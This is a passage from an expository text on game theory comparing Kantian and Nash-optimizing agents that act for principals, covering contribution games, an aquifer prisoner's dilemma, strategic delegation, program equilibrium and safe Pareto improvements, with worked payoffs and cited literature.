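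Where firms compete on price, the Kantian can do slightly better than a Nash optimizer. If it raises its price by 1, its rival's best response rises by 0.25. The Kantian can choose a scale on which the rival's imagined change matches this real one, and it then sets the price it would choose if it could move first. It earns 44.64, while two Nash optimizers would earn 44.44 each. A firm that chooses quantities cannot gain this way, because its rival's best response to a higher output is to produce less, and on an increasing scale both outputs must move in the same direction.

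The advantage of 0.2 depends on the rival seeing the scale and believing that it is final. Sloev and Lianos verify that the Kantian would not want a small common rescaling in these two markets, but they do not establish whether it might want a large one.

### Universalizing over fellow Kantians

In the mixed encounters, the Kantian wrongly imagines that the Nash optimizer will change course along with it. Grafton, Kompas and Long (2017), in *A brave new world?*, therefore ask which agents an agent should imagine acting as it does, and call these its co-movers. A Nash optimizer's only co-mover is itself, while Roemer's Kantian includes everybody. In the case that Grafton and his co-authors consider most relevant, the Kantians include one another and take the Nash optimizers' actions as given.

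When two of the ten agents in the contribution game are Kantian, they contribute 4 each if both use the multiplicative test and include everybody, because the square of each one's contribution must then equal the total. If they include only each other, each assumes that its partner will match any extra unit it contributes. It therefore contributes until a further unit costs 2, which happens at a contribution of 2.

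| | Total contributed | Each Kantian's principal receives | Each Nash optimizer's principal receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All ten are Nash optimizers** | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| **Two Kantians include everybody** | 16 | 8 | 15.5 |
| **Two Kantians include only each other** | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |

The narrower test turns a loss of 1.5 into a gain of 0.5, although the free riders' principals still do better. With any number k of Kantians in the contribution game, each Kantian contributes k, and its principal receives (k − 1)²/2 more than if all the agents had been Nash optimizers. A lone Kantian has nobody else to include, so it plays a best response and its principal loses nothing.

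Grafton and his co-authors apply the idea to countries that choose how much to emit. In equilibrium, the Kantian countries act as if they had merged into a single Nash optimizer playing against the rest. As the share of Kantians rises, the environment improves and both kinds of country become better off. *A Dynamic Game with Interaction between Kantian Players and Nashian Players* (2019) reaches a similar result for a resource that people exploit over many periods. If enough of them are Kantian, they can avoid much of the usual overuse without punishing anyone. This finding is about the resource and doesn't establish how the Kantians fare compared with its other users.

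In Long's model of contributions to a public good, the Nash optimizers' advantage over the Kantians shrinks as the share of Kantians grows. Whether it shrinks depends on the payoffs. In the contribution game with the narrower test, the advantage grows from 1.5 with two Kantians to 12 with five.

Acting as a merged body does not always help either. Suppose three firms share the market in which each firm's profit per unit is 12 minus total output. Three Nash optimizers would produce 3 units each and earn 9 each. If two of the firms are Kantians that include only each other, they cut their output to 2 each and the third firm expands to 4. The Kantians then earn 8 each, less than they would have earned as Nash optimizers, while the third firm earns 16.

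Kantian firms again do better under price competition. Long connects this with a known result that a merger between a few firms can be profitable under price competition. He also writes that the Kantian firms can earn more than the Nash optimizers. This can't happen if the firms are identical, because a Nash optimizer could match the Kantians' higher price, and doing so would already earn it more than they earn.

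This repair also relies on Kantians recognizing each other. If one of the two supposed Kantians in the group of ten is really a Nash optimizer, the other contributes 2 while everyone else contributes 1, and its principal gets 9. Compared with a group of ten Nash optimizers, she gains 0.5 if the partner is genuine and loses 0.5 if it isn't, so the arrangement is worth having only if the partner is more likely than not to be genuine.

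### Going only part of the way

An agent that can't recognize Kantians at all can still limit its principal's losses by being less Kantian itself. Kordonis (2016) assumes that people imagine themselves as members of groups and choose as if everyone in the group had to follow the same strategy. The imagined group can range from the person alone, which gives Nash optimization, to everybody.

Suppose an agent in the two-agent contribution game gives weight α to the other agent matching its contribution, and otherwise takes the other agent's contribution as given. The agent then estimates the return on an extra unit as 1 + α, so it contributes 1 + α. The table shows what its principal gets.

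| Weight α | Against a Nash optimizer | Against an agent with the same α |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **0.1** | 1.495 | 1.595 |
| **0.5** | 1.375 | 1.875 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 |

The principal loses α²/2 when her agent meets a Nash optimizer and gains α − α²/2 when it meets an agent with the same α. When α is small, the possible gain is many times the possible loss. At α = 0.1, she could lose 0.005 or gain 0.095. Her agent does not need to identify which kind of agent it has met. She can expect at least 1.5 as long as the chance of meeting an agent with the same α is at least α/2. But with a small α, she gives up most of what full cooperation would have brought her.

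Partial reasoning works less well when the choice is all or nothing. In the aquifer game, suppose A's agent gives weight 0.4 to B's agent doing the same as it does. If it otherwise expects defection, cooperating seems worth 1.2 and defecting 1, so it cooperates. If it otherwise expects cooperation, cooperating seems worth 3 and defecting 3.4, so it defects. The agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators because the gain from defecting is larger against a cooperator, and a weight between 1/3 and 1/2 outweighs only the smaller gain.

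### Which standard each repair restores

All these agents already meet the same-aim standard, so they don't need the repairs to meet it. Even the Kantian firm that earns nothing compared only its own profits.

The repairs differ in whether they meet the best-response standard. A conditional Kantian that judges the others correctly and an agent that measures contributions from the Nash level both meet it against defectors but not among cooperators. An agent that includes only fellow Kantians meets it if it turns out to be the only Kantian. In the group of ten, the two Kantians together play a best response to the other eight, but either could have got its own principal 10.5 instead of 10 by contributing 1. A partial Kantian never quite meets the standard, though at α = 0.1 the loss is small enough that few principals would notice it.

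The Kantian firm that announces a scale for its prices also fails the best-response standard, since it charges 7.14 when its best response would be 6.70. Yet it earns its owner slightly more than either firm would earn if both were Nash optimizers, because its rival expects it to charge the higher price.

The authorization standard depends on what the principal has agreed to. A farm owner could understand the instruction "Keep to the limit as long as enough of the others do", and might well give it if she also knew what her agent counted as enough. She is less likely to approve of a saint, unless she is willing to accept losses to start a movement. The other repairs would require her to accept a starting level for the scale, or a value of α, which are harder to explain. She would also need to know how often her agent misjudges the others. An owner in the group of ten who agreed that her agent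 should cooperate with a partner expected to get 10. If the partner proves to be a Nash optimizer, she gets 9, and she has authorized that result only if she knew it could happen.

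## Whether a principal would choose a Kantian agent

A principal may be right to appoint a Kantian agent even though it may pass up a gain for her. B's agent may keep to the pumping limit only if it expects A's agent to do the same. In that case, the kind of agent A sends affects what B's agent does, although A's agent cannot influence B's by its action alone when both move at once. A self-interested principal will therefore want the kind of agent that would bring her the most, which depends largely on what the other agents can see.

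### How well the agents must recognize each other

Suppose many farm owners each appoint either a Kantian or a Nash optimizer, and the agents meet in random pairs to play the aquifer game once. A share k of the other agents is Kantian. The figures below are calculated from the aquifer payoffs, not taken from a published paper.

If agents can't tell Kantians from Nash optimizers, each owner faces the same choice as an agent that puts the chance of meeting a cooperator at k. A Kantian that cooperates with everyone earns her 3k on average, while a Nash optimizer earns her 1 + 4k, so no self-interested owner appoints a Kantian.

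Now suppose every agent can see which kind it has met, and the Kantians are conditional, meaning they defect against Nash optimizers. A Kantian then averages 3k + (1 − k), or 1 + 2k, while a Nash optimizer can exploit nobody and gets 1. The Kantian never does worse, and it does better whenever there is another Kantian to meet. Sloev and Lianos reach the same conclusion for their Kantian that measures contributions from the Nash level.

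Recognition will usually be imperfect. Suppose a Kantian recognizes a fellow Kantian 90% of the time and mistakes a Nash optimizer for a Kantian 10% of the time, and that the two agents judge each other independently. If A and B have both appointed Kantians, there are four possibilities, since each agent may or may not recognize the other.

| | Chance | A receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Both agents recognize each other** | 81% | 3 |
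| **Only A's agent recognizes the other** | 9% | 0 |
| **Only B's agent recognizes the other** | 9% | 5 |
| **Neither recognizes the other** | 1% | 1 |

A's Kantian averages 2.89 against another Kantian. Against a Nash optimizer, it gets 1 when it judges correctly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. If a share k of the agents it may meet are Kantian, appointing a Kantian brings A 2.89k + 0.9(1 − k), or 0.9 + 1.99k. A Nash optimizer gets 5 from the one Kantian in ten that misjudges it and 1 from everyone else, so it brings her 1 + 0.4k. The Kantian is the better appointment when 1.59k is more than 0.1, or when k is above about 6%.

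At that threshold, Nash optimizers outnumber Kantians fifteen to one, and most of the agents that a Kantian cooperates with are Nash optimizers it has misjudged. The principal still does equally well with either type of agent because these mistakes reduce the Kantian's payoff only slightly. In meetings with Nash optimizers, the Kantian earns 0.1 less on average than a Nash optimizer would, and in meetings with Kantians it earns 1.49 more.

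The threshold rises quickly as judgement gets worse. In the next table, a Kantian has the same chance of judging either kind correctly.

| Chance of a correct judgement | Appointing a Kantian pays if the share of Kantians exceeds |
|---|---|
| **90%** | 6% |
| **80%** | 17% |
| **70%** | 42% |
| **60%** | (it never pays) |

Below about 63%, an owner does better with a Nash optimizer even if everyone else has appointed a Kantian.

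### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar comparison in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to argue that self-interest gives people a reason to be moral. A straightforward maximizer does whatever serves her best in each situation. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people who share her disposition and otherwise looks after herself. She reasons about keeping to a joint plan instead of applying the uniform test, but in the prisoner's dilemma she does the same as a conditional Kantian.

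Gauthier considers people whose dispositions are transparent to others, and then "translucent" people, whose dispositions others can judge better than by guessing but sometimes get wrong. For translucent people, his conclusion depends on how accurate the judgements are and how many constrained maximizers there are, as in the table.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility of accidental exploitation to Gauthier's model. The 90% calculation also allows for this, since a Kantian sometimes cooperates with a fellow Kantian that has failed to recognize it. Franssen also objects to constrained maximization as a strategic choice, arguing that Gauthier's case may hold only for a single actor who enters a population of people who merely follow rules and do not choose rationally themselves.

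The appointment calculation is open to the same objection, because it holds k fixed while A decides. If all the owners are choosing, k is the result of their choices. With 90% recognition, a district that starts with fewer than 6% Kantians will lose them, and one that starts with more than 6% will end up with only Kantians. In a district of Nash optimizers, the first owner to appoint a Kantian gets 0.9 instead of 1. So she needs reason to expect that other owners will follow, just as a conditional Kantian needs reason to expect that other agents will cooperate.

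### Kantians in an evolving population

Curry and Roemer (2012), in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, replace the owner's choice with natural selection. Kantian and Nash optimizers in a large population meet in random pairs each period, and the type that earns more on average grows faster. When players can identify each other's type, Kantians cooperate among themselves but play the Nash strategy against Nash optimizers, and they drive the Nash optimizers to extinction.

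When players can't identify each other, the result is the reverse, even though Curry and Roemer's Kantian is more cautious than one that cooperates with everybody. It knows the share k of Kantians in the population, and assumes that a fellow Kantian will cooperate with the same probability as itself and that a Nash optimizer will defect. With the aquifer payoffs, it always cooperates if k is at least 1/2, never cooperates if k is 1/4 or less, and cooperates with probability 2 − 1/(2k) in between. At k = 1/2 it earns 1.5 while a Nash optimizer earns 3. Curry and Roemer prove that, for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the Kantian either always defects, which makes it indistinguishable from a Nash optimizer, or earns less than a Nash optimizer does.

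They find the same pattern in a second game, in which one of two players, chosen at random, divides a prize. A Nash optimizer keeps everything if chosen. Two Kantians each get half, and because both dislike risk, they prefer half for certain to an even chance of the whole.

Kantians might try to identify each other by a signal, which biologists and economists call a secret handshake, but a Nash optimizer gains by learning it. In the calculation with 90% recognition, Nash optimizers do better than Kantians in an almost wholly Kantian population once they can pass for Kantians more than about 47% of the time. A principal has the same incentive, since she would most like to send an agent that looks Kantian to everyone and then defects.

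Curry and Roemer suggest that people, unlike animals, can defend themselves by punishing anyone who exchanges Kantian signals with another player and then defects. Punishing every defector would be a mistake, because Kantians are supposed to defect against Nash optimizers, but someone who has exchanged the signals can't claim that she took the other player for one. This defence requires both a record of the signals and later dealings in which to punish her, and a game that two agents play only once has neither.

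### Agents whose instructions the other side can see

A principal can gain from an agent's known habits even if the agent isn't Kantian. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can benefit from sending an agent whose instructions rule out concessions, provided the other side knows about the instructions. Economists call this strategic delegation.

In the earlier example of two firms, profit per unit is 12 minus their total output, and each firm earns 16 when both managers are Nash optimizers. If one owner publicly binds her manager to produce 6, the rival's best response is 3, and the owner earns 18. Her manager fails the best-response standard, because the best response to 3 is 4.5, which would earn her 20.25. But the rival would not have cut its output to 3 if her manager had been free to produce 4.5. If the instruction were secret, the rival would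 still produce 4, and the owner would earn only 12.

This owner gained at her rival's expense, but both owners lose if both do this. If each can publicly tell her manager to count every unit sold as worth some extra amount, each chooses an extra 2.4 in equilibrium. Each firm then produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, down from 16.

Other contracts can lead to cooperation. Suppose each farm owner publicly fines her manager 3 for defecting against a cooperator, and the managers care about their owner's payoff minus the fine. Against a cooperator, a manager now gets 2 from defecting and 3 from cooperating. Against a defector, defecting is still best. If both owners use this contract, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and neither owner gains by dropping the fine, because the other manager would then expect defection and defect too. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. *Observable Contracts*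 (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when everyone knows the contracts, principals can choose them so that an efficient outcome is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only one in which everyone's plan is still a best response at each later stage of the game.

The other side must also believe that the contract will last. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* deals with two firms whose owners can renegotiate with their managers until the contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value in this case, and the owners can use them to reach a wide range of outcomes, including the largest joint profit. The result would be different if A could quietly cancel the fine after B's manager had started to rely on it, because A would then want to cancel it.

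### Programs that read each other

If the agent is software, the other side may be able to inspect it. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program to play on her behalf, and each program can read the other's text. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects.

If A and B both submit this program, each gets 3. If B submits anything else, the texts differ, A's program defects, and B gets at most 1. Neither owner can gain by changing her program, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Submitting this program is A's best response when B submits it too, even though cooperating with a cooperator is not a best response in the aquifer game.

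Exact comparison is fragile, since an extra space in one of the texts would make both programs defect. A sturdier program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. With the aquifer payoffs, as long as ε is at most one third, an owner can't gain by submitting a program that defects against this one some or all of the time.

Even when players can read each other's programs, the result may be unfair. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on her. That payoff is 1 in the aquifer game, so there is a program equilibrium in which A always cooperates and B cooperates half the time, which gives A 1.5 and B 4. An owner who has found a partner with a matching program still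 has to check what payoff the program gives her.

Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, uses program equilibria to extend Kantian equilibrium to more games, and warns that the extension inherits the problems of program equilibria. He also shows that two Kantians can fail to coordinate even when each knows the other is Kantian. In one of his games, two actions are equally good, and each player gets 5 if both choose the same one. If they choose different ones, one player gets 1 and the other gets 2. Two Kantians who pick between these actions at random average 3.25 each, less than the 4 each would get if both chose a third action, which neither thinks is best for everyone. Principals who appoint Kantians for a game like this would need to settle beforehand which action their agents will choose.

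### Giving an agent different goals

A principal may trust her agent's judgement more than her own and be reluctant to tell it exactly what to do. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) ask whether principals can still change their agents' instructions so that every principal is sure to do at least as well as before, whatever the agents would have done.

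In their example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army. A country always does better by raising an army, whatever the other does, so by default both have armies. If both demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both refrain, each gets 1.

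The countries can instead tell their commissions not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of demands without armies as if it were worth −3. Such a clash actually does no harm and leaves each country with 1. The commissions now face a game with the same structure as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they will make the same demands as they would with armies. Each outcome is then as good for both countries as its counterpart with armies, except the clash, which is better by 4. If the commissions play the symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands the desert one time in four, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. Neither country needs to know these probabilities to see that it won't end up worse off.

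Each country's instruction must apply only if the other country has given the matching one, since otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. The example also counts against the same-aim standard. A commission that follows its instructions ranks a harmless clash below giving way, although the clash is worth 1 to its country and giving way is worth 0. It serves its country by having a preference the country doesn't share, which a Kantian agent never does.

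Sometimes only one principal needs to change her agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. Whatever Robot 2 does, Robot 1's owner would gain if her robot stole from the resource, so Robot 2 controls access tightly, which slows both robots down. If Robot 1's owner commits her robot to not stealing, and adjusts its goals so that the rest of the problem looks the same to it, Robot 2 can safely give it free access.

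Altered goals are difficult for the other side to verify. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe improvements based on commitments that the parties can check afterwards. Another approach, in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), leaves the agents' goals unchanged. The players commit in advance to an action, and in some versions a payment, for each combination of tokens, which are mere words. They then choose their tokens.

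One of their examples is a version of chicken, a game in which each side can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If each side expects to be the only one that dares, no single agreed outcome will satisfy both. With the tokens, the corresponding payoffs are −2 each, 4 each, and 5 and 3. The players really receive these payoffs, so an agent could pursue its principal's true interest throughout. Both principals can accept the arrangement even if they disagree about who would have won.

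### Why large groups lose members

The contribution game extends the question of appointment to more than two agents. If k of the n agents are Kantians that include only one another in the uniform test, each of them contributes k, and its principal receives n − k + k²/2. These results again follow directly from the definitions.

Suppose one of these principals replaces her Kantian with a Nash optimizer, and the remaining k − 1 Kantians see this and adjust. Her own agent now contributes 1 instead of k, which would raise her payoff by (k − 1)²/2 if nothing else changed. But each of the others now has one fewer partner and cuts its contribution by 1, which lowers her payoff by k − 1. Her net gain is (k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

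| Size of the Kantian group, out of ten agents | Principal receives if she stays | Principal receives if she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 10 | 9.5 |
| **3** | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| **4** | 14 | 15.5 |
| **10** | 50 | 81.5 |

A principal therefore gains from its agent's membership in a group of two, breaks even in a group of three, and loses money in any larger group. The number of agents outside the group makes no difference. With ten Nash optimizers, each principal would get 9.5. All ten principals would be far better off with ten Kantians, but each would prefer its own agent to be the only Nash optimizer.

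Recognition doesn't solve this problem, because everyone in the example already knows who is Kantian. The remaining Kantians react too mildly to a departure to deter it. If they all went back to contributing 1 as soon as one left, a principal in a group of ten would get 9.5 by leaving instead of 81.5, so she would stay. Programs like Tennenholtz's could carry out such a threat. But doing so would leave the nine other principals with 9.5 each instead of the 41.5 they could get by continuing without her, so they would have to bind their agents to the threat in advance.

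### After the others have committed

Suppose appointing a Kantian has worked as A hoped. B's agent has recognized A's agent as a Kantian and has irrevocably kept to the limit. A's agent has yet to act, and nothing it does now can change what B's agent has done. A would get 3 if her agent cooperates and 5 if it defects. She tells it to defect. Would it be loyal to refuse?

One answer is that an agent loyal to A would not cooperate once B's agent has done so. The reason for appointing a Kantian was to get B's agent to cooperate, and that has happened. The agent now has to choose between 3 and 5 for A, whose interest it is supposed to serve. In Gauthier's argument, as MacIntosh sets it out in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a cooperative disposition for its benefits, and once a person has it, it is rational to act on it towards similarly disposed people. Critics doubt the second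 step. A person may benefit from being disposed to keep to the limit, but that doesn't show that they benefit from keeping to it when the time comes. The objection is stronger for an agent, because the agent would be using A's earlier decision to overrule A herself.

The other answer is that A appointed the agent to refuse such requests. An agent that would defect on request is a Nash optimizer that waits to be asked, and if B's agent had recognized it as one, A would have got 1. She could never have chosen 5, only an agent that would get her 3 or one that would get her 1, and any agent that could get her 3 would have to refuse her now. On this view, the agent is faithful to the whole arrangement she made for her own benefit, including the part that has become inconvenient.

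Much depends on whether A had kept the power to call off her agent. If she had, and B's agent could see it, B's agent had no reason to cooperate and the problem wouldn't have arisen. If she had given up the power and everyone knew it, as with a program she can no longer alter, her message has no effect. The hard case is when she kept the power but B's agent believed she wouldn't use it. A then gains 2 by using it, and under the best-response standard, her agent should help her.

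The gain may be short-lived if the agent will deal with others who hear about it. If they now treat it as a Nash optimizer, A gets 1 instead of 3 each time it meets a Kantian, so the first such meeting cancels the 2 she gained. An agent that considers only A's payoff could refuse for that reason alone, and it would satisfy the best-response standard over the whole series of dealings. In a single meeting this reason is missing. (If the two agents are copies of one program, it may also be a mistake to assume that one could have defected while the other cooperated.)

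Under the authorization standard, the refusal is loyal if A understood when she appointed the agent that it would refuse an order to defect, and agreed to that to get the payoff of 3. The refusal is much harder to defend as loyal if she knew only that her agent was "cooperative" and assumed she would have the final say. The law has its own rules on what a principal must understand for her consent to count and whether she can withdraw it.

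## Whether "what if we all did this?" is a sound question for an agent to ask

A's agent controls only A's pumps, so it may be unable to choose between the two outcomes that the uniform test compares. If it cooperates because of this comparison and A ends up with 0, she can fairly ask why her agent thought the comparison mattered.

Sometimes the question does matter. Suppose the local water board is voting on a limit that would bind both farms, and A's agent has the casting vote. Its vote changes what everybody does, so even a Nash optimizer would compare 3 with 1 and vote for the limit. If the board never enforced the rule, the same agent would go back to pumping all it could. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017), in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation*, describe a similar person, who votes for compulsory recycling but doesn't recycle while it is voluntary,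 because her own rubbish makes almost no difference. They point out that she is not following Kant's categorical imperative, but by the best-response standard an agent that behaved like her would be serving its principal perfectly.

Without a vote, an agent needs some other reason to imagine everybody changing course. It might predict that the other agent will make the same choice it does. It might be keeping a commitment to reason this way, because A gains when others know that its agent does so. Or it might think it morally wrong to pump more than it would want everyone to pump. Roemer has defended the question sometimes on grounds of self-interest and sometimes on grounds of morality.

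### Roemer's defence

In his 2015 paper, Roemer writes that a player who chooses the strategy she would like everyone to play acts entirely from self-interest and is not irrational to choose this way. He calls Nash reasoning "autarchic" because each player treats the others as an inert part of her surroundings.

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre describe a rational person as one who has consistent aims and picks the option that serves them best, given whatever she regards as outside her control. A Nash optimizer regards the other players' actions as outside her control, while a simple Kantian optimizer regards nothing as outside hers and picks the best of the outcomes in which everyone acts alike. Both may maximize without error, so the dispute is over which outcomes to consider. The Kantian leaves out those that would give A 0 or 5. If B's agent can defect while A's cooperates, A could get 0,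 and A's agent should have considered that outcome.

Self-interest can also give different answers at different times. Roemer discusses a trust game in which two players draw lots to decide who goes first. Suppose each starts with 10. The first player sends any part of her 10 to the second, who receives three times that amount and then returns as much as she likes. Nash optimizers send nothing, and each keeps 10. Before the draw, Roemer's Kantian chooses the plan she would like both players to follow. If she dislikes risk, that plan is for the first player to send everything and the second to return 20, which leaves each with 20.

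Before the draw, this plan is in A's interest. But suppose A's agent draws second place, receives 30 and now holds 40. Returning 20 costs A 20, and she can no longer gain anything by it. Self-interest explains why A would have wanted both players to follow the plan, but it doesn't explain why her agent should now carry out its part.

In 2018, Roemer gave morality a larger role. He suggested that many people cooperate because they have come to believe it is right to take the action they would like everyone to take, not because they fear punishment. He locates this morality in how people optimize rather than in their preferences. Shaviro (2019), reporting in *Tax policy colloquium, week 4* on a seminar Roemer gave on the paper, describes Roemer's Kantian as someone who cooperates because it is right, without presuming that her decision will affect anyone else's. This removes the objection that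 A's agent cannot change what B's agent does, since A's agent no longer claims that it can. But A's interest is then no longer her agent's only reason for acting as it does.

In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, his reply to a journal symposium on his book, Roemer (2020) admits that he had been ambiguous about whether Kantian optimization is a rational approach in some situations or a moral one. The difference may hardly matter to someone who cooperates at her own expense. If she loses money, she can decide for herself whether it was a bad bet or the cost of behaving well. But an agent that loses A's money owes her an explanation, and having misjudged the other side is a different explanation from having thought that cooperating was right.

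Itai Sher's *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* (2020) addresses the equilibrium's normative side. Proving that an outcome is efficient doesn't settle the normative question, because an outcome can be good for a group without giving each member a reason to do her part. Rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that would do the most good if everyone followed them, could supply that reason. In the extended abstract of *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021), Istrate mentions it as a possible interpretation of Kantian equilibrium. This interpretation would be awkward for A, because a rule utilitarian counts everybody's good, and an agent who cooperated for this reason would therefore be working for B as well.

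Success might also vindicate the Kantian question, since it can't be altogether foolish if the people who ask it tend to prosper. Roemer claimed that Kantians drive Nash optimizers to extinction in games of pure coordination, where the players want only to choose alike. Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction?*, tested this claim with an explicit model of evolution and found that it does not always hold, because Nash optimizers who have already settled on the best common action do as well as Kantians.

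### Magical thinking and conditional norms

The social theorist Jon Elster, another of Roemer's critics, relates Kant's formula to research on magical thinking, in which people act as if their choices could affect something they can't. In a 1984 study, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked students to imagine an election. They told some that the turnout of their own party's supporters would decide it, and others that the turnout of unaligned voters would. The first group was more willing to vote, although one vote counts the same in both cases.

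If A's agent keeps to the limit because it half believes that this will make B's agent do so too, it is mistaken about cause and effect, and A is worse off as a result. The agent may still be loyal by the same-aim standard, but A would have good reason to replace it.

It isn't clear that people who cooperate usually make this mistake. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre asked twenty students to choose between circle and square. Circle paid €10 if the temperature in Istanbul was below 16 degrees and €1 if it was above. Square paid €15 or €6, so it was better by €5 in any weather, and all twenty chose it. In another experiment, the payoffs were the same but depended on whether an anonymous stranger chose circle or square, and 13 of 46 participants chose circle. Asked for their reasons, people who had cooperated in this and similar experiments most often said that joint earnings would be higher. The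 second most common reason was the Kantian one, that they would like everybody to make this choice.

Neither reason includes a belief that one's own choice affects the stranger's, though people don't always know why they acted as they did. The most common reason, trying to raise joint earnings, should worry a principal more than the Kantian one does, because an agent with that aim gives weight to the other side's earnings.

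Elster explains much cooperation by norms that depend on what others do. In *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms*, Elster (2005) distinguishes quasi-moral norms from social and moral norms. Social norms take effect when others can see what a person does, and quasi-moral norms when she can see what others do. Gold quotes his formula for the quasi-moral norm of cooperation, "cooperate if and only if most others do". Roemer's conditional Kantians follow a norm of this kind, but Elster calls people "Kantian" only if they cooperate whatever others do.

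Suppose the neighbours can read A's water meter and would refuse to lend machinery to her if she overpumped. An agent that keeps to the limit for this reason secures A's access to the machinery, and a Nash optimizer that took the neighbours' reaction into account would also keep to the limit. But if nobody can read the meter, and the agent keeps to the limit only because it has seen the others do so, A forgoes 2 and gets nothing in return.

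Shaviro says he doesn't want to be a sucker, who cooperates when everyone else defects, or a jerk, who defects when everyone else cooperates. Many people probably feel the same, but only the wish not to be a sucker saves a principal money.

### Rules instead of actions

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees objected in the symposium that Roemer's theory prescribes actions, whereas Kant's imperative prescribes maxims for choosing actions. Roemer presumes that they are right. *Individual maxim tokens not abstract maxim types* defines a maxim as a principle that a person wills and by which she governs her actions, such as making a lying promise to get ready money. A maxim can make her action depend on what other people do, so she can universalize it without imagining everybody doing the same thing.

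Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre give an example in which this makes a large difference. Two players each choose circle or square. They get 100 each if they choose differently, 10 each if both choose circle, and 6 each if both choose square. A Kantian who must pick one action for both players picks circle, and each gets 10. If they could randomize, the same test would give them about 54 each on average. If the maxim is to do the opposite of what the other player does, they can get 100 each, provided something settles who chooses first.

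Gold recalls a similar case from the philosopher David Lewis. Two people on the telephone lose their connection, and if both ring back, both find the line engaged. They can solve the problem by following the same rule, "call back if and only if you made the original call", even though this means one of them calls and the other waits.

A might therefore prefer an agent that universalizes maxims, and an obvious maxim for it to adopt is "cooperate with those who cooperate". The table compares this with three other maxims in the aquifer game. It assumes that each agent can see the other's maxim, and that two agents who share a conditional maxim will cooperate.

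| Maxim of A's agent | A receives if B's agent has the same maxim | A receives if B's agent always defects | A receives if B's agent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Cooperate with those who cooperate** | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on it** | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1 | 5 |

"Cooperate with those who cooperate" protects A from getting 0, but it isn't the only maxim that passes the test. The first three all give A 3 if everybody holds them. If every agent held the maxim of cooperating only when the other's cooperation depends on it, no agent would cooperate unconditionally. Imagining that world therefore can't show an agent what is wrong with exploiting a saint, because there would be no saints in it. Judged by A's payoff alone, this maxim is also at least as good as any other in every column.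 An agent that prefers to cooperate with saints must have some further reason, such as thinking it unfair to exploit them.

The protection also depends on whether the agents can see each other's maxims. If two agents choose at the same moment, and each will cooperate only if it has evidence that the other will, both may defect without breaking the maxim.

Conditional maxims are most useful when partial cooperation is worse than none. *Maxim and Principle Contractualism* discusses a case by the philosopher Abelard Podgorski in which an action produces a great good if enough people do it but is counterproductive if too few do. Suppose a hundred farms could share the cost of a canal that will be worthless unless at least sixty pay. An agent that pays because it would like everyone to pay may waste its principal's money. It can avoid this by adopting the maxim "pay if at least fifty-nine others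 will", as long as it correctly predicts what the others will do.

Gold points out that once people can describe actions in different ways, one can explain almost any behaviour afterwards by finding a rule that fits it. For example, two players who must choose between the same two events every week could take turns, or go to one event twice and then the other twice, starting with either event. So an agent that is free to choose its maxim and has lost A's money could probably find one that it would have liked everyone to follow. A would be better protected if the agent had to tell her its maxim in advance.

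A maxim can fail Kant's test without making every act done under it wrong. If all agents always play best responses for their principals, A and B get 1 each, so neither owner would want everyone to have that maxim. Yet an agent that follows it does nothing wrong when it pays A's electricity bill on time to avoid a fine. Derek Parfit raised this objection against Kant's own formula. Best-response loyalty may therefore be harmless most of the time, even if it is a poor general policy for agents.

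### When the other agent really does match

A's agent has a stronger reason to ask what would happen if both acted alike if they probably will. Suppose that B's agent will make the same choice as A's with probability p, whichever choice that is. If A's agent cooperates, A gets 3 when the choices match and 0 when they don't, which is 3p on average. If it defects, A gets 1 when they match and 5 when they don't, an average of

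p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

If A treats her own choice as evidence about the other's, cooperating has the higher conditional expected payoff when 3p > 5 − 4p, where p is the probability that their choices match. This holds when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the choices match 90% of the time, cooperating gives A 2.7 on average and defecting gives her 1.4.

The condition "whichever choice that is" matters because A's agent needs more than trust that the other side will cooperate. It also needs evidence that the other side would be less likely to cooperate if A's agent defected. Let a be the chance that B's agent cooperates if A's does, and b the chance that it cooperates if A's defects. Cooperating then brings A 3a on average and defecting brings her 1 + 4b, so cooperating is better for her only if 3a > 1 + 4b. If nine agents in ten cooperate regardless of what A's agent does, then a and b are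 both 0.9, and A gets an average of 2.7 from cooperating but 4.6 from defecting.

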